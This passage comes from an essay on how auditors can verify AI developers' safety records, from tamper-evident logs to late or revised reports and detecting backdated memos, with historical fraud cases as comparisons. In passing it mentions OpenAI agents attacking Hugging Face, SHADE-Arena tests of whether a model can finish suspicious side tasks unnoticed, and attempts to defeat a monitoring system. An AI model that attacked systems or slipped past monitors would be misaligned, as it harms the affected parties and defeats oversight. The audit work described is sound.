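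A developer can reduce this problem by logging the start of each test before anyone sees a result, and by allowing access to the model only through the system that writes the log. An abandoned test would then appear in the log as a start with no finish. Special hardware could eventually let outsiders check that the recording software was in place, by giving them a signed statement of which program a machine is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen hardware key would defeat it.

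#### The gap in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a serious gap in its safety logs. The company uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not operate on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

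Chaining and anchoring Anthropic's classifier log every minute would not have exposed the eleven-month gap. Every check would have passed, because nobody altered or removed an entry. A log without warnings from the contractor platforms looks the same whether the contractors behaved well or the classifiers were off. Anthropic did not notice the gap while it lasted, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

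One setting controlled both the safeguard and the record of whether it worked, so a single fault disabled the two together. An auditor can look for this arrangement by asking what happens to the log when someone turns a safeguard off. Ideally, the software would record any change to the setting in a log that the setting does not control. The auditor can also compare totals from separate systems. If the contractor platforms handled millions of exchanges in June 2025 and the classifiers processed none, comparing the totals would reveal the gap within a month, without anyone reading a conversation.

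Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the human users had written in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful potential uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

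The weak point of this late analysis is that reading the conversations Sonnet 5 flagged could not show staff how many harmful ones it missed. If staff also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 was harmful. Among 133 million exchanges, that would still allow about 133,000. Staff would learn more by hiding known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model found.

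Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web. An auditor should draw the same conclusion about any company that finds such a gap. An auditor can learn little about the particular conversations from a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, but a good deal about how well the company checks that its logs are running.

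#### Transcripts from OpenAI

Outside investigators can sometimes estimate how much is missing from the records a company gives them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their visit was planned for two days but grew to six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address limitations in the first sets of data.

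The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection is useful for studying the attackers but gives little evidence of how many other agents were involved or stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them in the first set, which it selected with a simple search for agents that used the shared message board. An outsider can judge that rule more easily because it does not depend on anyone's view of what counts as part of the attack.

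To test completeness, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, so the investigators could read only a bit over 90% of the activity. The method works because OpenAI had kept the messages separately from the transcripts. It cannot detect an action that left no trace in either place.

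The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's work but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. Their sequence of events is therefore a reconstruction from records made at the time, and they label it as one. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were inaccurate in places. Hashing every transcript on the day OpenAI collected it would have preserved those inaccuracies.

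OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. OpenAI could, however, remove non-public information from the published account, except for descriptions of the scope and terms of the investigators' work. The investigators state at the top of the account that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, as they would with an auditor who had seen a confidential file.

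### The week of the Model R release

Entries are also unprotected from when the software writes them until the next anchor. The biology test in the Model R log finished at 14:00 UTC on Monday 9 March, 14 hours after the developer had sent that week's hash to the archive. The developer sent the next hash at 00:00 on Monday 16 March, when Model R had been public for 79 hours.

Suppose an engineer discovers on Friday 13 March that nobody ran the biology test. The engineer runs it, dates the entry 14:00 on 9 March, inserts it between the entries for the other two tests and rebuilds the chain from that point. On Monday the developer sends the head of the altered log to the archive. When the auditor recomputes the chain in September, it matches both anchors.

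The auditor can conclude that somebody added the entry to the log between 00:00 on 9 March and 00:00 on 16 March, because the second anchor covers it and the first does not. The company learned of the audit only in September, so the entry cannot have been forged in response to it. But the release also happened during that week, and the anchors cannot show whether the entry was added before or after it.

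More frequent anchors would have settled the matter. The fees in the table are based on about $0.0023 per anchor, the price Bindschaedler and colleagues projected for a low-cost network. An archive or timestamping service would charge differently.

| Anchoring schedule | When an anchor first covers the 9 March entry | Fees per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every Monday at 00:00 | 16 March, 00:00, 79 hours after the release | $0.12 |
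| Every day at 00:00 | 10 March, 00:00, 65 hours before the release | $0.84 |
| Every hour | 9 March, 15:00, 74 hours before the release | $20 |

At these prices, a developer does not need to limit anchoring to once a week to save money. A fixed schedule is also not ideal, because a test may finish minutes before a release. The developer could set its release software to lodge the log's hash and wait for confirmation before making a model public. Somebody outside the release team should also check that the anchors arrive on time, since a company could delay one to give itself more time to edit its log.

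For Model R, the auditor needs other evidence of what the log contained before 17:00 on 12 March. A nightly backup from 10 or 11 March would be enough if the release team could not alter it. If the manager's sign-off email had quoted the head of the log, the mail server's copy would show that the entry existed by 15:20 on 11 March. If the developer rents its computing power, the provider's usage records could show whether a job of the right size was running early in the afternoon of 9 March. Those records would come from outside the company, so the engineer who rebuilt the chain could not have changed them.

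The review memo was never in the log. If the reviewer had entered the memo's hash on 10 March, the weekly anchor would at least have shown that the memo existed by 16 March, rather than only by 3 September.

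## System cards and risk reports as evidence

There is no trace of the Model R memo from before September, but the system card was public on 12 March, nearly six months before the company learned of the audit. Suppose the card contains the sentence "Our safety team reviewed the biology results before release and judged the risk acceptable." The card proves that the company made that claim on the day of the release. If staff now give a different account of what the review concluded, the auditor can ask them to explain the contradiction.

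The card is much weaker evidence that the review happened. Policy staff who were not at the review may have written the sentence or copied it from the previous model's card. Assume again the invented figure of 70% for the auditor's initial belief in the review. If a template puts the sentence in 90% of cards when there was a review and 50% when there was none, reading it raises the probability only to 81%. A specific statement, for example that the reviewers had asked for an extra filter on questions about toxins, is harder to copy. If it would appear 30% of the time after a review and 3% of the time without one, reading it raises the probability from 70% to 96%. The auditor can look for a template by comparing the company's earlier cards.

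### What outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 61 safety claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It tested whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only about 13 claims (21%) passed. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the company had not fully described the test procedure, or readers lacked access to the setting in which the company had run the test.

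A claim that fails this test may still be true. Chaudhury also presents the study as a proof of concept, with a custom scoring scheme. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the actual share could be between about 13% and 33%.

An auditor inside the company can overcome some of these problems, because the company can grant access to the test setting and the evaluation log may contain the procedure. Ambiguous wording is harder to resolve. If a company wrote in March that it had "tested the safeguards", its staff can decide in September which safeguards they meant. The auditor then has to rely on the staff's explanation or find a record from March that shows which safeguards were tested.

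*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring public claims from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as threat model, test evidence and safeguards, with weights that add up to 100. Samadi reports confidence in the underlying evidence separately, because a company can write a clear document about evidence that no outsider can see. The governance category, which covers who judged the evidence and who could challenge them, has a weight of 12. A claim with full marks everywhere else and nothing about who reviewed it would therefore score 88, so an auditor checking for a review should look at the governance score rather than the total.

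### Tracing a claim to its records

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) checks a sentence from Anthropic's February 2026 report against the records behind it. In an internal survey, Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The report said, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

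Anthropic had already disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and that it had followed up with them. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". The records therefore show that eleven people initially put the chance below 50%, four did so after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's summary had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

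The survey form revealed other problems. Anthropic had asked about "modest" improvements but left that word out of the report, slightly overstating the result. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of these conversations. An auditor with more access should ask for the messages themselves.

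METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the evidence in the report was enough to show it. METR relied on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. An auditor judging the release decision cannot count those months, because that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate document on the same model, shows that errors in a card can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them. Anthropic had published the model's score on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less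 worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. Anthropic also told METR that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's basic human review of those tasks largely reassured METR.

#### The claim in the Model R card

The auditor of Model R can trace the card's sentence in the same way. It implies that a biology test produced results, that the safety team read them and judged the risk acceptable, and that all this happened before 17:00 UTC on 12 March. The card also gives the score, 3 dangerous answers out of 200.

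The log entry for 9 March has the same score as the system card. The weekly anchor shows only that the entry existed by 16 March, but a web archive saved the card at 18:40 on 12 March, so the score existed by then. If somebody produced the score after the release, they had only 100 minutes to do it. The company could still have made up the score for the card and copied it into the log the next day. The auditor can test this by recounting the saved answers, since a forger would also have had to supply 200 answers, exactly three of them dangerous.

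| Part of the claim | Record | When it must have existed by | Before the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company claimed a review | System card | 18:40 on 12 March, from the web archive | Not shown, by 100 minutes |
| The test gave this score | Log entry | 18:40 on 12 March, because the card quotes the score | Not shown, by 100 minutes |
| The safety team reviewed it | Memo | 3 September | Not shown |
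| A manager approved the release | Sign-off email | 15:20 on 11 March | Yes |

The memo also mentions three dangerous answers out of 200, but that does not help to date it, because anybody could have read the figure in the card after 12 March. The auditor should ask the employee who wrote the card's sentence about the review where the information came from. If it came from a message that the reviewer sent on 10 March, that message may be better evidence than the memo.

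### Late documents and missing ones

A system card published with a model shows what the company was prepared to claim at release, but a report published weeks later cannot show that, because the company may have learned more in the meantime. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had prepared a sabotage risk report and would publish it shortly after the launch. METR received a draft on 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. By then the model had been public for weeks, so the people who approved the launch cannot have read the revised version. To find out what they did read, an auditor would need the draft that existed on launch day, with its editing history.

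Late publication can also break the law, because California requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A company that followed its own review policy but published the system card a month late would have broken that rule. The auditor should report the late publication separately from the finding that the company followed its policy.

Some models never get a system card. A missing card is weak evidence that the company skipped the review, unless the company normally publishes one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release. The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through the company's full set of pre-deployment tests. Anthropic does review models before internal use, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), that review is much shorter and consists mostly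 of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier saved versions of the model. An auditor would have to find out whether anyone took notes of the discussions and how much the model changed after the tests.

### Revised documents

A company can change a public document without changing the date on its cover. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April 2026 on its cover, but a log inside lists changes made on 10 April. One change clarifies that Anthropic had tried to defeat only a key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. An earlier file from Anthropic has the same title and cover date but no log. Two readers citing the 7 April report could therefore disagree about how much Anthropic had tested.

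The change log shows which section to check but doesn't reproduce the old wording, so an auditor needs both versions of the file. Without a log, the auditor can look for smaller signs of revision, such as a changed page number. In the two Anthropic files, the contents page lists the section on this testing on page 12 in the earlier version and page 13 in the later one.

The web archive that saved the Model R card can provide outside evidence of changes. Archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine store timestamped copies of public pages. If the 12 March copy lacked the sentence about the safety team but the live card included it, the auditor would know that somebody had added it later. A 20 August copy that also lacked it would show that the edit came after that date, and perhaps after the company learned of the audit. However, archives save pages at irregular times and may not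 save the PDFs those pages link to. The auditor should also ask journalists, researchers and customers whether they downloaded the card in March.

Companies also make silent edits for innocent reasons, such as correcting a spelling mistake. An auditor should ask whether an edit changed the meaning of a safety claim, and whether the company can supply every earlier version, since without them the company cannot easily prove that the edit was harmless.

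#### Two reviews of one report

Outside reviewers can also hold dated versions of a report. METR received the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft of its comments on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published a separate review of each version and recommended the first to readers because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. The second review lists the issues it removed: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already partly resolved.

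A reader who saw only the second review would think better of Anthropic's original reasoning than METR did. One issue removed from that review was that Anthropic had based a central argument on misalignment arising from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although misalignment could also arise in other stages of training. An auditor with both reviews can tell which arguments Anthropic already had on 11 February and which it improved after criticism.

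METR did the same for the February risk report. On 27 April it gave Anthropic one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the corrections METR expected, including to the summary of the survey. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication while METR was piloting the process, but it didn't veto any of these reviews. METR made only one change to them for confidentiality, rewording a minor issue about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

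According to Samadi, Anthropic updated the February report on 26 May. The title of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still gives only "February 2026", so anyone who cites it should add the date of the version they used. Citations of safety policies should also identify the version. Samadi found that a research dossier had relied on an outdated version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, and replaced it with version 3.1, which the company published on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was right for describing current policy, but an auditor of a model that Google had released on 12 March would need version 3.0, which was in force at the time.

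#### Cut-off dates

Many risk reports give a cut-off date for their evidence. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage focused largely on the situation up to 20 August 2025, when the company completed the draft it sent to reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October, 69 days later. The August 2026 report had a cut-off of 15 July and appeared 30 days later. thezvi observed that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

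The cut-off helps an auditor decide whether an omission matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. If an incident from 10 March is missing, an auditor should ask why, but an incident from 20 March falls outside the period covered. A report's text can still change after the cut-off. Anthropic edited its pilot report after 20 August, partly in response to the reviewers, so a sentence in the October version may not have been in the August draft.

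### The February rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. In its August report, the company revised its rating of that earlier risk to low. The February assessment had not accounted for the contractor platforms, where the weapons filters and their log were off at the time. rud.is calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

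The February report still shows what Anthropic believed and claimed in February. The correction shows that the claim rested on incomplete information, and Anthropic says it had not noticed the gap at the time. An auditor should therefore treat the rating as a mistake unless a record shows that an employee knew about the filters, which would make the rating a false statement.

An auditor who read only the February edition could miss this correction, which Anthropic made in a later report. For any public claim about Model R, the auditor should also read everything the company has published since.

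The August report also raised a separate rating, for the present risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. thezvi objects that the words have no strict definition, which makes the conclusion partly a matter of impression. This also makes the rating hard to audit. If a company had defined "low" as, say, a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year, an auditor could check whether the evidence fitted the definition. Without one, the auditor can check only whether the company followed its own process for choosing the word.

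### Claude's review of the draft

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or excessively redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic included the result in the report.

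Claude called the text candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, it said one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, it said a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, it said Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in greater detail.

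The review is valuable mainly because Claude could search messages that staff had written for each other, some of which probably contradicted the draft, while METR depended on the materials and answers that Anthropic supplied. A reader of the published report cannot judge how important a fully redacted incident was. Claude also wrote that the decision to raise the risk level had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An auditor could ask for the messages about that decision, which staff would have written before they knew the outcome.

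The criticisms are more credible because Anthropic printed them despite gaining little by doing so. The praise deserves less weight because Claude, a model Anthropic trained, was assessing a report about Anthropic's models, a conflict it disclosed at the start. The company also chose the question, the channels and the documents, and decided whether to publish. If staff had left the most damaging channel out of the search, Claude could still have sincerely called the draft faithful.

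A model can read far more in 24 minutes than a person can, so the auditor should worry less about the review's speed than about what it missed. As with the contractor transcripts, staff could measure this by planting false statements that internal messages contradict and counting how many Claude finds. They should also disclose how many times they ran the review, since they could have published only the mildest of several answers.

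Using several models would reduce the risk that one model's blind spot goes unnoticed. METR recommended this to Anthropic for important automated checks, such as scanning training tasks, ideally with people verifying the results. For a risk report, an outside auditor could choose the channels to search and use another developer's model to search them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can demand an external review of these reports, but had not done so when Anthropic published the August edition.

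## Tests for records written after the event

A web archive established the date of Model R's system card, but no outsider saved the review memo. To find out whether the memo was written after the release, the auditor has to examine it and compare it with data from systems its writer did not control. The auditor starts with tests that need only the documents in the file, then runs those that need data from the company's systems. Interviews come last, because questioning people alerts anyone who might want to change a record.

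| Test | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The record refers to something that came later | A template or linked chart updated itself |
| Order | A step has an earlier date than one it depended on | Time zones, or approval of one part while testing continued |
| Editing dates | Staff edited many records shortly before the audit | A busy period for releases, or a move to new software |
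| Repetition | Several records contain the same text or data | A standard form, or a test that gives the same answer each time |
| Outside sources | Calendars, chat, billing or access logs conflict with the record | An informal meeting, or a shared account |
| Interviews | The people named in the record disagree about the event | Ordinary forgetting |

All these signs also appear in genuine files. The auditor can find out how often by running the same test on memos from other releases that nobody has reason to doubt. If half of those memos also refer to something later than their date, a later reference in the Model R memo is weak evidence that it was written after the event.

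### References to later events

A memo dated March but written in September may accidentally include details that nobody knew in March. It might use the model's public name though staff still used a code name in March, give a colleague a job title she received in June, or follow a form that the company introduced in July. The auditor can list such changes with their dates and check each record for any that came after the date it bears.

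If a record mentions something that came after its stated date, only that mention must have been added later. After a launch, for example, an administrator may replace a code name with the public name in every document in a folder. Some templates insert the current department name whenever someone opens the file, and a chart linked to a results page can update automatically. An earlier copy or an editing history would show whether the rest of the text changed too.

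Hindsight is harder to detect than a wrong name. A memo may discuss at length the one flaw that users later found and only briefly mention ten other results. A good reviewer sometimes does foresee the right problem, so one such memo doesn't prove hindsight. But reviewers who don't know the future also raise concerns about problems that never occur. If 20 memos contain hardly any of these concerns, the auditor should suspect that somebody wrote or edited the memos after the outcomes were known.

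### Dates in an impossible order

The auditor then lists the steps the records describe and checks that each could have happened on its stated date. A manager cannot have weighed results on 11 March from a test that finished on 13 March, and a reviewer who joined the company in April cannot have signed a memo in March.

A reversal of a few hours is often a time-zone error. A longer one may mean that the manager approved the release in stages, and the auditor can check this against the approval message. A file with every date in order is weak evidence of honesty, since Deloitte's Canadian staff produced such files by adjusting the dates.

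### Many edits shortly before an audit

Suppose another developer negotiates with an audit firm for several weeks before it receives formal notice of the audit. It has 24 sign-offs from the past year, and the version history shows that staff last edited six of them in the 14 days before the notice. If each edit had fallen on a random day, the chance of any one landing in that fortnight would be 14/365, or about 3.8%. The auditor would expect to find fewer than one of the 24 there. The chance of exactly k edits in the fortnight is:

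P(k) = C(24, k) × (14/365)ᵏ × (351/365)²⁴⁻ᵏ

C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k sign-offs from 24. The formula gives a probability of 39% for no edits, 37% for one and 17% for two. The probabilities for six to 24 edits add up to about 0.0002, or roughly one in 4,200.

This is the chance of seeing the cluster if the edits fell at random. It is not the chance that the staff are honest, because honest edits do not fall at random either. Suppose the developer released a model in five sizes during that fortnight, each with its own sign-off, and staff edited each sign-off on the day of release. The releases would then explain five of the six edits, and the auditor would have to account for only one edit among the other 19 sign-offs. If the edits to those 19 fell at random, the chance of at least one falling in the fortnight would be 52%.

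The auditor must also choose the fortnight before looking at the data. The chance that at least one fortnight in the year contains six or more of the edits is between 2% and 3%, about a hundred times the chance for a fortnight chosen in advance. An auditor who searched the files of 40 honest companies for each company's busiest fortnight would expect to find about one such cluster.

If releases do not explain the edits, the auditor should compare the record before and after each edit. Six spelling corrections are harmless, but if all six edits added the sentence "The safety team reviewed these results", somebody was probably preparing for the audit.

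### Backdated stock options

Financial economists used patterns across thousands of stock option grant dates to detect backdating that no single document revealed. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. A company that picks the date afterwards can choose a day just before the price rose.

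In 2005 Erik Lie examined 5,977 stock option grants made to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Share prices tended to do unusually badly before the grant date and unusually well after it. Even the part of the price movement that reflected the whole market followed this pattern. Lie concluded that the companies must have set the dates retroactively, unless executives could forecast the market.

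That left other explanations open. Some research suggested that executives have a little skill at forecasting the market, and a company could hold back good news until after a grant. A change in the law provided a better test. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant to the US Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days, whereas many had previously reported only after the end of the financial year. If companies were choosing dates in hindsight, the new rule would leave them little time to do it.

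*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compares grants from before and after the reporting rule changed. Under the old rule, the abnormal return was larger than under the new one, by about six times in the week before the grant and five times in the week after it. After the change, the pattern vanished among grants reported within one day, persisted among those reported on the second day, and was stronger still among those reported late. Executives and investors may have grown more careful after the Enron scandal, but this would not explain why the pattern varied with the reporting delay.

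Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, a group of consultants, point out that research on backdating has used random grant dates as its benchmark. A company might honestly grant options after its share price falls, for instance to keep staff from leaving. But honest timing of this kind should also appear in grants that executives reported at once, and it did not.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was. They subtracted the share return in the 20 trading days before each grant from the return in the 20 days after it. Without manipulation, about half of these differences should be negative. If companies manipulated a fraction p of the grants, and every manipulated grant had a positive difference, the fraction q of negative differences would be:

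q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

In their sample of 39,888 grants, about 43% of the differences were negative, which gives a p of about 14% (their more exact figure was 13.6%).

| Unscheduled grants priced at the market | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all grants | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

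The estimates cover every kind of manipulation, but most of it was probably backdating, because Heron and Lie found a manipulation rate of only 0.3% among all grants reported within one day. The method gives much weaker evidence against a particular company. Under the old rule, 23% of grants were manipulated, and half of the honest 77% would also have shown a positive difference. A grant with a positive difference therefore had only about a 37% chance of having been manipulated. Similarly, a cluster of edited sign-offs can justify reading all 24 but cannot show that any one of them is false.

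### Copied measurements at British Nuclear Fuels

When staff have to supply data, copying existing data is often the quickest way to fill a gap. In 1999 the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) was making fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium oxides at Sellafield in north-west England. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, describes the checks. A laser measured the diameter of every pellet at three points. Workers then measured about 5% of the accepted pellets by hand, an extra check the customer had specified, and typed the results into a spreadsheet.

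On 20 August 1999 a member of the quality control team at a nuclear fuel plant noticed similarities between the data for successive lots. Two weeks later a worker admitted falsifying data. Workers had copied some of the figures from earlier spreadsheets and, according to *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, changed the lot and batch numbers so that each sheet looked genuine. Government inspectors concluded that four of the plant's five shifts had some involvement.

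Nuclear Engineering International reported that BNFL at first said the problem did not affect the fuel already on its way to Japan. By 16 December inspectors had told the Japanese government that four of the eight fuel assemblies in Japan contained pellets with suspect data. The customer, Kansai Electric, searched the records itself and found that workers had falsified 22 of 193 lots in a second consignment, according to The Independent. An auditor who finds one copied record should therefore check everything the same people produced in the same way, and not rely on the company's first estimate of how much is affected.

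According to edie, three lots delivered to Japan had data sheets of about 600 measurements each that were too similar. BNFL denied that these were further falsifications. Some matches are normal because pellets from one machine have similar diameters. If genuine readings took one of ten values equally often, two unrelated sheets of 600 would match at about 60 positions. With only three equally common values, they would match at about 200. The auditor has to compare the suspect sheets with undisputed pairs before deciding how many matches are too many.

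Auditors should also compare AI evaluation records for repeated text. Developers can run a model with settings that remove most of the randomness from its answers, so two tests of the same version may produce almost identical text without any copying. But if 200 long answers from Model R match those of an earlier model word for word, somebody probably copied them or tested the wrong model. Review memos also share standard paragraphs, so the auditor should remove the template before looking for repeated text. If a concern about one model reappears in the next three memos with only the name changed, the auditor should ask why.

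### Minutes written by language models

Repetition can reveal that a record was copied, but a forger with a language model doesn't need to copy. Given the evaluation log, the sign-off email, the system card and a few of the reviewer's old memos, the model can write minutes of a safety meeting in about a minute, with a list of attendees, some objections, and a decision that agrees with every document supplied. A person would need hours to invent the same minutes.

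Convincing detail is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. In the earlier invented example, a request for an extra filter on toxin questions raised the probability of a review from 70% to 96%, because such a detail would appear only 3% of the time if no review had taken place. If the same detail is in a memo, and easier drafting has raised that 3% to 20%, the probability rises only to 78%.

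Using an AI model to write a record can also leave evidence. If staff used a company account, the service may have stored their request and the time they sent it. The model may have added a false detail, such as the presence of a colleague who was on holiday. It may also have included results from after the supposed date of the meeting because they were in the material staff gave it.

Minutes drafted by a model can be accurate and made at the time, because meeting software can transcribe a discussion and summarise it as soon as it ends. The company should keep the transcript too, because a summary can omit an important objection.

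Software meant to detect AI-written text gives the auditor little help. OpenAI reported that the detector it released in January 2023 recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. If the auditor had thought it 10% likely that a model wrote the Model R memo, a positive result at those rates would have raised the figure only to 24%.

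Newer AI-text detectors may be more accurate, but even a perfect one would not show when somebody wrote a memo or whether a review took place. Suppose staff use a model to tidy up half of a company's honest memos and 90% of its backdated ones, and the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular memo is backdated. If a perfect detector found AI text in the memo, that chance would rise to about 17%. It would be unfair to accuse the reviewer on that evidence, particularly if company policy allows drafting with a model. The auditor can ask the reviewer whether they used a model and what they gave it.

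### Sources the writer did not control

Even well-written minutes have to agree with records that their writer could not edit. On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear power station in New Hampshire compared an operator's inspection log with the security department's record of card-key entries. The operator had marked some areas as satisfactory although the door records indicated that nobody had entered them. *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to every nuclear plant, reports that similar comparisons found false entries at two other plants and none at a fourth. According to the Herald-Guide's *Waterford 3 contractors falsified inspection records*, the first clue to the falsification at that Louisiana plant was a missing door alarm that security staff usually received during inspection rounds.

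The commission then had inspectors compare door records with logs nationwide. They found at least one mismatch at about 30 sites, according to the NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993). Some operators believed their signature meant only that somebody had completed the round. At one plant, managers found that operators could not reasonably finish the required rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. The plant's own instructions had therefore contributed to its unreliable logs.

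For Model R, four sources could show what the reviewer did on 10 March:

- **Calendars.** A meeting invitation in several people's calendars is better evidence than an entry in one, which its owner could have added in September. People also hold meetings without sending invitations.
- **Chat.** A message such as "back after the safety review" places the review in the day's ordinary business. Its absence means little if the company deletes old messages or the team shares an office.
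- **Compute billing.** A bill from an outside provider can confirm that a test ran, and roughly how large it was, but not that anyone read the results.
- **Access logs.** These may show which account opened the biology results and for how long. A reviewer may also have read a printed copy, or used a colleague's account.

The auditor can also use access logs to compare the time spent with the work claimed. Reading 200 answers at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes. If the reviewer's account had the results open for only 25 minutes, the reviewer may have read a sample, a summary, or only the answers that software had flagged. Any of these could be acceptable, unless the memo states that the reviewer read all 200.

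A reviewer's absence from several records is more serious than absence from one. Someone who read the answers on paper would be missing from the access log but would probably appear in the chat or a calendar, while someone who never did the review would be missing from all three.

Emails were crucial evidence in a British case about false minutes. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, inspected the accounting firm KPMG's audits of the construction company Carillion and the technology company Regenersis. *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) reports that members of the audit teams altered and created documents during the inspections, and presented them as work from the time of the audits that they had accidentally left off the file. One manager told a junior colleague to copy the minutes of meetings into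 an old document, according to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*. An old file may keep its original creation date when someone edits it, so a quick look at the file's properties might not have exposed the minutes.

The inspectors learned of the deception only because KPMG reported it. The firm also provided emails and other documents from the time, which the tribunal described as fundamental to its decisions. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) records a fine of £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million for the firm's self-reporting, cooperation and admissions. An auditor who has only the documents a company chose to put in the file could easily be deceived by similar minutes.

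### Separate interviews

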